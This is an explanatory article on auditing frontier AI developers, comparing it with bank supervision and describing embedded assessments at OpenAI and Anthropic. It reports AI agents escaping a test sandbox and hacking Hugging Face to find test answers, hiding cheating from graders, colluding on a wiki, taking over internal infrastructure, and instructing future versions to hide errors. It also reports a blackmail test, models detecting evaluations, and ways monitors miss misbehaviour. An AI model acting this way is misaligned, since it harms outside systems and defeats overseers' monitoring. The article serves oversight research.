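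Even a complete list would go out of date, because companies keep changing the models they use. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a developer assesses in January, then retrains daily in February while connecting it to more of its internal tools. By March the model may be able to do much more, but if the developer considers each change minor, officials will hear nothing before the next quarterly summary. That summary may also omit the changes if the developer hasn't reassessed the model. Bank examiners' ratings went out of date too, and a model can probably change faster than a loan book.

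The state laws also call for developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but they don't define the word. It could apply when ten engineers rely on a model, or only when the model writes most of the company's code. Kwon and Casper suggest that regulators could set a threshold based on the computing power a company uses to run a model. That would be easier to check than the importance of the model's work, but a model that does a lot of harmless work might exceed the threshold while a dangerous one stays below it.

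They also suggest that developers could keep records of every change to a model for officials to inspect. Nuclear regulators already have inspectors at power plants with live access to monitoring data. Companies have good reasons to worry about leaks, especially of model weights, but inspectors could read the records on the company's premises. Illinois will allow developers to require this of auditors.

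The table runs roughly from the least official access to the most. The last row is only a proposal.

| Regime | What officials receive | Can they demand the underlying data? | Can they test models or enter systems? | Place in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (criteria by 2028, register by 2029) | Information about auditors | No | No | Oversight of auditors, not developers |
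| White House accord (September 2026) | Nothing by legal right | No | No | Voluntary self-policing with outside auditors |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Summaries of internal risk, usually quarterly, and incident reports within 15 days | Not under the Act, except through a lawsuit | No | Self-report |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Similar summaries, and incident reports within 72 hours | Not yet, though new rules could require more detail | No | Self-report |
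| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Similar summaries and incident reports, plus a redacted audit every year | No explicit right | No, but a paid auditor sees internal materials | Self-report with an outside check |
| UK and US government testing | Results of their own tests | Only if the developer agrees | They can test models if the developer agrees | Direct access by invitation |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (enforceable since August 2026) | Detailed reports on marketed models, serious incident reports and answers to requests | Yes | They can test models under certain conditions, but Articles 91 and 92 don't mention browsing internal records | Self-report backed by some direct access |
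| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Materials on request | Yes, including code, training data and model weights | The Department of Energy could evaluate models | Direct access, if the department knows whom to ask |

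## What have AI developers disclosed themselves, and what have outsiders found from inside?

Officials would have had trouble asking about one of the two models behind the most serious AI incident of 2026, because OpenAI never meant to release it and only a small number of staff used it. In July, agents running on this model and on GPT-5.6 Sol got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. (An agent is an AI system that works on a task for a long time without a person directing each step.) The agents were looking for the answers to the test, which measured their hacking ability.

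### Late discovery and late disclosure

The public can hear about an incident late because the developer doesn't know what its agents have done, or because it knows and hasn't said. Outside access helps with late disclosure, since anyone who can read the company's incident records learns what its staff know. Late discovery is harder to fix, because outsiders would have to find something in the raw data that staff had missed, or take seriously something that staff had dismissed.

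The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives enough dates to separate the two.

| Date | What happened | Days until OpenAI told Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | 55 |
| 27 June | Monitoring software raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test and let the test continue | 23 |
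| 5 July | After another alert, staff found that agents had taken over a piece of internal software, and shut it down. Testing resumed on 7 July | 15 |
| 11 July | Agents began to break into Hugging Face's systems, and continued until 13 July | 9 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | 4 |
| 19 July | A further alert led OpenAI to investigate | 1 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face | 0 |

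OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to discover what its agents had done and one more to tell the public, so a shorter legal deadline for reporting incidents would have made almost no difference. Hugging Face had noticed the attack first and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, disclosed it without knowing whose agent was responsible.

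The bigger loss was in the seven weeks before the break-in, when OpenAI's staff saw three warnings. In the formula r × n × j × a, the weak step was j, judging the warnings correctly, since they had arrived and somebody had noticed them. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incidents had not understood why the agents' messages to each other mattered. It accepts in hindsight that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

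An outside assessor with a live feed of alerts could have seen the 27 June alert two weeks before the break-in. With no test to finish, she might have called for a halt sooner. But she would have known less about the software than the staff who decided to carry on, and the alert would have been one of many. OpenAI did act on the July alert, but the agents were back on the internet by 8 July. So an earlier warning might not have prevented the attack unless it had persuaded OpenAI to stop the tests altogether.

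Some of the delay was in disclosure, though. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and did not mention the earlier alerts. A week later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted OpenAI's brief update with Hugging Face's detailed one. OpenAI described some earlier incidents at a security conference on 5 August. Anyone with access to OpenAI's records could have learned of the missed warnings in July, but they made headlines, such as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), only when the technical report came out on 26 August, three months after the first warning.

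### Other incidents in 2026

Other cases have fewer public dates, so the table sometimes gives only the latest date by which something must have happened.

| Incident | Began | Developer knew | Public knew | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models enter three outside organisations' systems from misconfigured tests | April | By 30 July | 30 July | Three to four months in all |
| OpenAI's models read non-public data on Australian government websites | June | By 16 November | By 16 November | At most five and a half months in all |
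| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | Nine days to discover, one to disclose |
| An OpenAI agent gets out during training and contacts an outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes | By 25 September | At most five days, almost all after discovery |

Anadolu Agency reported the Anthropic dates in July 2026. If Anthropic learned of the breaches in April, it delayed disclosing them, and an assessor who read its incident records could have shortened that delay by months. If Anthropic found out only in late July, an assessor would have had to discover the breaches independently. In the weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems, according to Axios. They may have checked old tests because of what had happened at OpenAI, or they may have already known and found it easier to speak once a rival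 had.

Press Trust of India reported in September that OpenAI had stopped the training run and disclosed the episode. But according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California alleges that the run continued for two hours after OpenAI's systems detected the problem, because nothing stopped it automatically and human reviewers had not yet intervened.

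That allegation comes from a lawsuit that California's Attorney General filed on 16 November. The state also says that by then OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told investigators of more than 80. The Attorney General had subpoenaed the company in October.

If the figures are right, the public had heard about only a third of the incidents. Both figures come from OpenAI, so they are still self-reports. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the incidents are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has tested the claims. The two counts may also use different definitions, and OpenAI may have left cases that harmed nobody out of its public list. In a statement to CBS News, reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI said its effort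 to understand such behaviour had been extensive and transparent, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

The subpoena was in effect an information request, since OpenAI searched its own records. That was apparently enough to triple the number of known incidents, though it came months after most of the events in the table.

Outsiders have found some incidents without access to firms' internal data. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on an old German-language wiki by agents that called themselves OpenAI's. The agents were apparently sharing answers to a timed research task, for which they were supposed to read the internet but not write to it. The people who found the posts reconstructed them from the site's public edit history. They think OpenAI's staff also discovered the activity, because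 it fell sharply soon afterwards. They call their findings preliminary because they can see only what the agents posted. OpenAI's records contain the agents' reasoning, which would reveal much more about their motives.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, carried out the first two assessments from inside a developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes both as limited, because one was a trial and the other investigated a single incident.

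In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's own agents. His task was to look for ways an agent could misbehave without the monitors catching it. 4o4-ai's *Red-teaming Anthropic's internal agent monitoring systems* says Anthropic gave him substantial access to the relevant systems and information, and its staff answered his questions throughout.

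He found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about, some of which it has since fixed. METR judged that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Like a good bank examination, the exercise found problems before they had caused a known incident and gave outsiders some reason to believe a self-report they couldn't check. It is the best evidence so far that an assessor inside an AI company can find problems early.

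But it is one person's work on part of one company's monitoring. Within a few weeks, Anthropic's models had begun to get into other organisations' systems from its misconfigured tests. It is unclear whether the monitoring METR examined covered those tests, so the incidents don't show that the assessor missed anything, only that a good report on one system is weak evidence about the next. Similarly, the Portuguese banks stopped propping up weak firms only in the industries that inspectors had checked.

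METR has also learned a lot without visiting companies' offices. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the report documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, so some outsiders knew before the summer that agents were misbehaving at each of them. However, the companies chose what to share and which non-public facts METR could publish.

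### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to study its agents' behavior. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the invitation was for two days, starting on 29 July, and the researchers could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI then invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days.

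OpenAI also set the scope. The researchers mainly examined the week of 7 to 13 July. According to the opening of their report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later takeover of some of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or OpenAI's plans to fix the problems. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thinks the takeover probably matters more than the attack on Hugging Face for judging how serious the incident was.

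The outside researchers could not run the model that did most of the damage, and they had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure. Readers' comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quote OpenAI's explanation that it had also blocked its own researchers from using the model. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody outside could test whether the model would do the same thing in slightly different circumstances.

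METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. OpenAI's report covered the full two months in fewer than 40 pages, while METR's ran to 91 pages and covered the crucial week in much more depth. METR's report changed the story mainly by showing the scale of the incident. People had thought that one or two agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR found that about 700 had, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It also described how the agents organised themselves and tried to hide their cheating from the software they thought was marking the test.

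Such findings would be hard to get from a reporting form, because nobody designing one would have thought to ask whether the agents had formed a society. The METR researchers would also have published a worse report, without knowing it, if OpenAI had held them to the original two days. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers, said their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days they had, and that they understood some of the most important points only on the last day.

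OpenAI shared more than 1,000 very long transcripts of what agents had done and thought. Three people working twelve hours a day for six days have 216 hours between them, or about 13 minutes per transcript if they do nothing else. The three therefore had to let AI models do most of the reading. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

Relying on AI readers was like Milldale's examiners asking one of the loan officers responsible for the office loans to summarise the files. Hjalmar Wijk of METR said that their AI readers were very credulous and were often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning. One reader failed to point out that an agent had been plainly deceptive. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the report's admission that the researchers noticed no lies in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis but weren't confident that they would have detected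 any.

OpenAI could ask for redactions, but the report says these removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes this. METR took no payment, though OpenAI covered the cost of running the AI models, which readers of the full report put at about $400,000. Some of those readers doubt that the report was independent at all, because METR needs OpenAI's goodwill to get access again. It is fair to worry that the researchers toned some things down, but they published a finding that made the incident look much worse than people had thought, and they listed what OpenAI had not let them examine.

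Both assessments were tiny by the standards of bank supervision. A surprise inspection of a small Italian bank took about 330 days of work. METR's work at Anthropic took about 15 working days, and the investigation at OpenAI took 18.

### What the companies promised and what they agreed

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to hosting outside evaluators permanently. The same day, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". The companies have since turned these promises into quite different arrangements.

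Anthropic moved first, naming the consulting firm Accenture as its evaluator in mid-September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch training, talk to staff and examine how it builds and uses its models. It also says nobody has yet settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding.

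OpenAI announced agreements with four research groups on 16 November, the day California sued the company. METR's first task concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. The table also draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, which summarises the announcement.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | Main limits |
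|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Safety practices, training and use of models | Promised access like an employee's | Anthropic pays, and the two firms do other business together |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons |
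| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, and later perhaps OpenAI's monitoring | Versions of the model from that run, with records of its training, tests and monitoring | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | No access beyond what OpenAI has approved |
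| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has published the most detailed terms, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, or about 500 working days in total, which is more than the Italian inspectors spent on one bank. They will publish two reports, including a list of the questions they couldn't answer. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask them to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

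The rule for interviews is stricter. If an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that his team has stopped reading a certain kind of alert, for example, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

This is partly reasonable, because staff can be wrong about their own company, and a supervisor would also want to check their remarks before acting on them. But a bank supervisor could demand the records of who had read the alerts and order the bank to start reading them again. Apollo, by contrast, might know about a dangerous habit but be able to tell the public only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

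### Do the terms amount to an employee's access?

Sydney Von Arx, a critic of OpenAI who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem really able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two can have a serious conversation. Von Arx considers interviews essential because employees "tell you what you're missing".

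Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the assessors' teams and gives each group different terms. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to talk to staff not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, says the assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for checking its safety claims.

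Both sides could be right. To find out whether a training run rewarded bad behaviour, the records of that run are much more useful than Slack messages. But the attack in July surprised the leaders who were supposed to handle such incidents, even though more junior staff had seen parts of it. An assessor who could read staff messages would have been much more likely to put those parts together than one who saw only what OpenAI thought relevant.

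Mowshowitz takes a position between the two. He is glad that OpenAI chose credible assessors when nobody was forcing it to, but he thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI's announcement presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord and, he notes, didn't mention the promise. The accord asks for an outside auditor or evaluator, which is a much easier standard to meet than giving outsiders an employee's access.

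If Anthropic keeps its word, Accenture will see more than OpenAI's assessors do, but it also has more reason to be lenient. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the company they assess. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that neither company's press release addressed the conflict. Anthropic did not respond to NPR, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases. Anthropic is also discussing trials with nonprofits, which would use their own money.

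The nonprofits are not completely independent either. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that using their products for free and working on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It shares a building with some of their employees, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work.

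Many of the ties between evaluators and AI companies are hard to avoid, because the field has only a few dozen organisations and most people who understand the technology have worked with somebody at the companies. The imbalance of power between the two may be a bigger problem. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help with biological weapons, agreed to evaluate GPT-6 Astra in five business days and got four. Under the evaluators' own voluntary standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio could have refused, but it would then have learned nothing about the model.

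### The dismissal of three researchers

Supervisors with access to staff learn little if the staff are afraid to talk. On 8 October three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, said publicly that OpenAI had fired them the week before. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. Talking to METR was his job. He believes he was really fired for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that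 he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. The three fired researchers warned OpenAI's safety leadership in a letter that the firings were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says an investigation found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers' letter described. It denies that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns and says it has never fired anyone for that. It added that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety groups and that it was finalising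 contracts with assessors.

Outsiders can't tell who is right because OpenAI has not published what its investigation found. The researchers may have shared something they shouldn't have, which would be easy to do when part of their job was explaining confidential systems to people outside the company. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR five weeks later, though the terms were narrower than METR wanted.

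The effect on other employees may be the same whoever is right. An engineer at OpenAI knows that a colleague lost his job after dealing with assessors, and that the company won't say exactly what the colleague did. An engineer with doubts about a training run might reasonably decide to answer Apollo's questions but volunteer nothing. California's whistle-blower protection may not cover a conversation with a private assessor. A bank examiner can question a bank's officers under oath, whereas Apollo relies on people on an approved list being willing to talk.

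## How far do the lessons of bank supervision apply to auditing AI developers?

Congress could let officials question OpenAI's engineers under oath, as bank examiners can question bankers. Wills thinks governments should supervise frontier AI developers much as they supervise banks. He proposes that the law forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepts supervision. Officials would start with regular reports, and could then ask for more information, read internal documents and sit in on meetings. At first they might only spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

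Wills doesn't recommend supervision for every industry, because it gives officials a lot of power, sometimes with little accountability. In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he would allow it only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, where the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could work. The last condition is the hardest to judge for AI, and the evidence from banks helps only as far as AI developers resemble banks.

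### Similarities

Supervisors watch the largest banks all year because a bank can get into trouble between annual examinations. AI developers change even faster, so an annual audit might describe a model that the company no longer uses. This is a good argument for continuous access, but supervisors would also have to act much faster than they do at banks. Large banks supervised by the New York Fed took an average of 1.4 years to resolve ordinary supervisory demands, and a developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

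Complexity is another reason to have supervisors who study one firm full-time. But nobody can fully explain why an AI model did what it did, whereas a banker can usually explain why he made a loan. Supervisors could still ask a developer's managers how they became comfortable with a decision. They would learn whether the managers had thought about the danger, but not whether they were right. Complexity therefore makes supervision both more necessary and less likely to succeed, as Tarullo found at large banks.

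There are also very few frontier developers, so a government could watch each one closely. If it supervised six, and each needed a team of 12 and another nine specialists, like the average large firm under the New York Fed, it would need 126 people. The OCC had about 720 examiners for its large banks. But officials would have much less idea of what is normal, because they would have only six developers to compare, with different models and monitoring, while Brazil's software can compare a bank with many similar ones.

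The least certain similarity between banking and AI is how much is at stake. Banks have failed many times, and the deposit insurer can count what each failure cost. Wills concedes that many of the risks from AI, especially the most serious, are still speculative. The attack on Hugging Face did happen, but it was far less severe than the catastrophes that the state laws describe. The stakes in AI may well be as high as in banking, but that is a judgement about what might happen.

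### Differences

Bank supervisors' measures of risk are imperfect, but supervisors can eventually check them against outcomes. If a bank says that 1% of its borrowers will default within a year, supervisors can count the defaults a year later. AI has no similar measure. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative about a model outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems become more complex.

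Experts also disagree about what existing tests mean. In a 2025 report, the UK's AI Security Institute criticised tests for "scheming", in which researchers check whether a model will secretly act against its developers' wishes. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute said many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses or control conditions. In one well-known experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional man's affair if he shut it down. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and repeatedly closed off the model's other options. Defenders reply that such tests show what a model can do in certain circumstances, even if it might never do so in ordinary use. A supervisor deciding whether to delay a release would need to know how likely the behaviour is in ordinary use.

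Even a good measure may stop working once it has consequences. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) warns of people optimising for a metric instead of what it is supposed to track. For example, the German banks' reported default probabilities fell once they were used to set capital requirements. Auditing AI is harder in another way. Inspecting a loan file doesn't make the borrower pay on time, but advanced AI models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and even what the test is for. Apollo Research (2026) points out that a deceptive model with this ability could seem harmless in tests and behave differently afterwards.

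Supervisors of AI also have no long record of failures to learn from. Cole and Gunther could test their model on 244 bank failures. No AI developer has yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody can compare internal data from two years before one with data from developers that avoided one. The best substitute is near misses. OpenAI alone has reportedly told investigators about more than 80. But near misses would help predict a catastrophe only if it began in the same way, and many of them might come from careless test designs that have little to do with the worst risks.

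Hiring staff may also be hard, since developers pay far more than governments. Wills hopes that some experts would accept less money for the chance to serve the public and make important decisions. Some evidence suggests that governments can hire such people. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how experts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product. The experts first thought that attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, but by combining them with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, they could take over the computer session the agent was using about half the time. But finding security flaws is an established profession, and far fewer people know how to judge whether a training run has made a model deceptive.

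The last difference is that AI systems produce much of the evidence about themselves. A model writes its own reasoning, and often another model monitors it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave instructions telling future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Loan officers can also write misleading files, but they don't control the borrower's payments, which come from outside the bank. The closest equivalent at an AI developer may be records that the model doesn't write, such as logs of network traffic and computing use. Supervisors should probably ask for these records first, although an agent that takes over internal software, as some did at OpenAI in July, might be able to change them too.

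### What could a supervisor ask to see?

A developer has several kinds of internal risk data, and a summary of each could be accurate but leave out something important.

| Internal data | What a summary could leave out | What direct access would add |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Failed attempts, changes to the test, and signs that the model recognised it | Every attempt, the model's reasoning, and the chance to run the test differently |
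| Training records | Bad behaviour that appeared halfway through and later became less visible | Earlier versions of the model, what training rewarded, and how staff responded to warning signs |
| Records of internal use | What the model could reach, and how many copies were running | Logs of agents' actions and a list of their permissions |
| Monitoring | Work that no monitor covers, and alerts that staff closed without reading | The alerts, the decisions made on them, and tests of whether monitors notice planted misbehaviour |
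| Incident records | Near misses, and the date of the first warning | A timeline from the first alert to the response |
| Staff interviews | Doubts and disagreements that nobody wrote down | Answers to questions that no form would include |

Training records matter because most outside tests used to happen just before a model's release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo Research proposes that outsiders routinely study whole training runs, including the tasks a model practised on and the rewards it received. Suppose a model learns to fake its results because this earns more reward, and its developer trains it to stop. A test of the finished model may find no faking, but it can't show whether the model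 became honest or just better at hiding the faking. The training records might show which is more likely.

Monitoring is the easiest of these to misrepresent without lying. Suppose a developer reports that its monitor catches 95% of the misbehaviour it sees. If the monitor covers only 60% of the agents' work, and staff respond properly to 80% of alerts, the share of misbehaviour that leads to a proper response is

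0.95 × 0.60 × 0.80 ≈ 46%

An assessor who saw only the 95% would think the company was much safer than it is. Charnock and colleagues therefore want assessors to check all three things.

### How many records would reviewers have to read?

Suppose a developer has 10 million records of its agents' work, and 1,000 of them, or one in 10,000, show an agent trying to avoid monitoring. If a share s of the records are bad, the chance that a random sample of n records includes at least one bad one is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, the same formula used for Milldale's loan files. A sample of 30,000 records would therefore have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 1,000. In general, reviewers need about 3/s records for a 95% chance, so a problem ten times rarer needs a sample ten times larger.

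But the reviewers must be able to draw from all the records. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 bad records come from hacking tests, which produced a million of the 10 million records. The developer leaves out the test records because it doesn't consider tests to be real use. Only 100 bad records remain among nine million, and a sample of 30,000 has a 28% chance of including at least one. If all 1,000 had come from the tests, the chance would be zero. This could happen even if the developer is honest, and the reviewers might never know that records were missing. They could guard against it by comparing the number of records with an independent figure, such as how much computing power the agents used.

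The reviewers must also recognise a bad record when they see it. If they recognise a share d, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − sd)ⁿ

| Chance of finding the problem in 30,000 records | Reviewers draw from all records | Developer leaves out the hacking tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers recognise every bad record | 95% | 28% |
| Reviewers recognise one in five | 45% | 6% |

A larger sample can make up for poor recognition, up to a point. Reviewers who recognised one bad record in five could get back to 95% by reading 150,000 records drawn from the whole set. If they never recognised this kind of misbehaviour, reading all 10 million wouldn't help.

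One person would need more than three years of full-time work to read 30,000 records at 13 minutes each, the time METR's team had per transcript at OpenAI. Reviewers therefore have to use AI models, and *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, says that these tools need evaluation themselves.

One way to measure d is to plant bad records in the sample and count how many the AI readers find. Planted records may be easier to spot than real ones, so the result is probably an upper limit on d. False alarms are also a problem. If the readers flagged 1% of harmless records, a sample of 30,000 would produce about 300 false alarms and at most a handful of real ones. People could check 300 records in about 65 hours, which is manageable.

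Random sampling also suits banks better than AI developers, partly because a few bad loans among thousands rarely sink a bank, so it usually matters little if an examiner misses them. At an AI developer, a single episode could do most of the harm. If only one record in 10 million mattered, a random sample of 30,000 would have a 0.3% chance of including it. Supervisors can use sampling to estimate how common a known kind of misbehaviour is, but they would need alerts, incident records and staff to find the single worst case.

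### Who can compel access, and who must act?

Charnock and colleagues offer the most complete design for assessments inside AI companies. Their paper comes from GovAI, the research group that also published Wills's proposal. They ask what evaluators should examine and publish, how they should gather information, when they should come and how long they should stay, where they should take serious concerns, and what terms should protect both sides.

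One proposal for auditing AI developers would start with how a company monitors and restricts its own AI agents, and whether its models behave as intended from training onwards. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing a request. The assessment would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information but not criticism. A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, and the company would publish which recommendations it accepted.

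Much of this fits the evidence from banks. Continuous access avoids the stale ratings of the 1980s, and a named person would make it harder for a warning to get lost, as one about Silicon Valley Bank did. But Charnock and colleagues would have serious concerns go to the company's board first. Evaluators would tell the government later, and only if the concerns were particularly serious or unresolved and other arrangements had failed. By then, the government might have very little time to act.

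Apollo's assessment at OpenAI is narrower. As Mowshowitz reports, OpenAI has asked it to test four claims:

- training did not encourage models to subvert OpenAI's intentions;
- demanding tests do not lead them to do so;
- they have not tried to do so during internal use;
- their reasoning would give them away if they tried.

These claims partly make up for the lack of an agreed measure of risk, because evidence could contradict each of them. They also depend on each other. Suppose Apollo initially estimates a 10% chance that a model has tried subversion during internal use, then finds no sign of it. If the model's reasoning would have revealed an attempt 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%. If it would have done so only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8%.

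An audit that tests specific claims may miss problems outside them. Apollo's access also covers only agreed models and periods, according to UA.News. A bank supervisor who noticed a strange trading position while checking loans could ask about it, but Apollo might need OpenAI's agreement before following up on something unexpected. Apollo's reports will at least list the questions it couldn't answer.

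Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in December, with access that Transluce says is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception, and can use at least one model that OpenAI has not released. It can't publish any results about unreleased models, even alarming ones, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full report.

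The table compares these arrangements with Wills's.

| Design | Who can compel access | Who pays | Who learns of the findings | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wills's public supervisor | The supervisor, by law | The public or, as is usual in finance, the supervised firms through fees | The supervisor | The developer, if the supervisor orders it |
| Charnock and colleagues' recommendations | Nobody, but the developer must explain a refusal | Agreed terms should keep evaluators independent | The developer, the public and, for serious concerns, the board | A named employee, with the board overseeing serious cases |
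| Apollo at OpenAI | Nobody, though OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data just because it is unfavourable | OpenAI provides tools and computing power | OpenAI, and the public through two reports | OpenAI decides |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Nobody, but Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused | Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI, the safety committee and, for released models only, the public | OpenAI decides |

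Only Wills's supervisor could both demand information and order a change. The private assessors have an advantage over bank examiners, whose findings are mostly secret, because they can publish and let other experts check their reasoning if their contracts allow it. Soni and Mehraj's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that in another pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research gave the company a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. Unlike in some earlier work, the two groups couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

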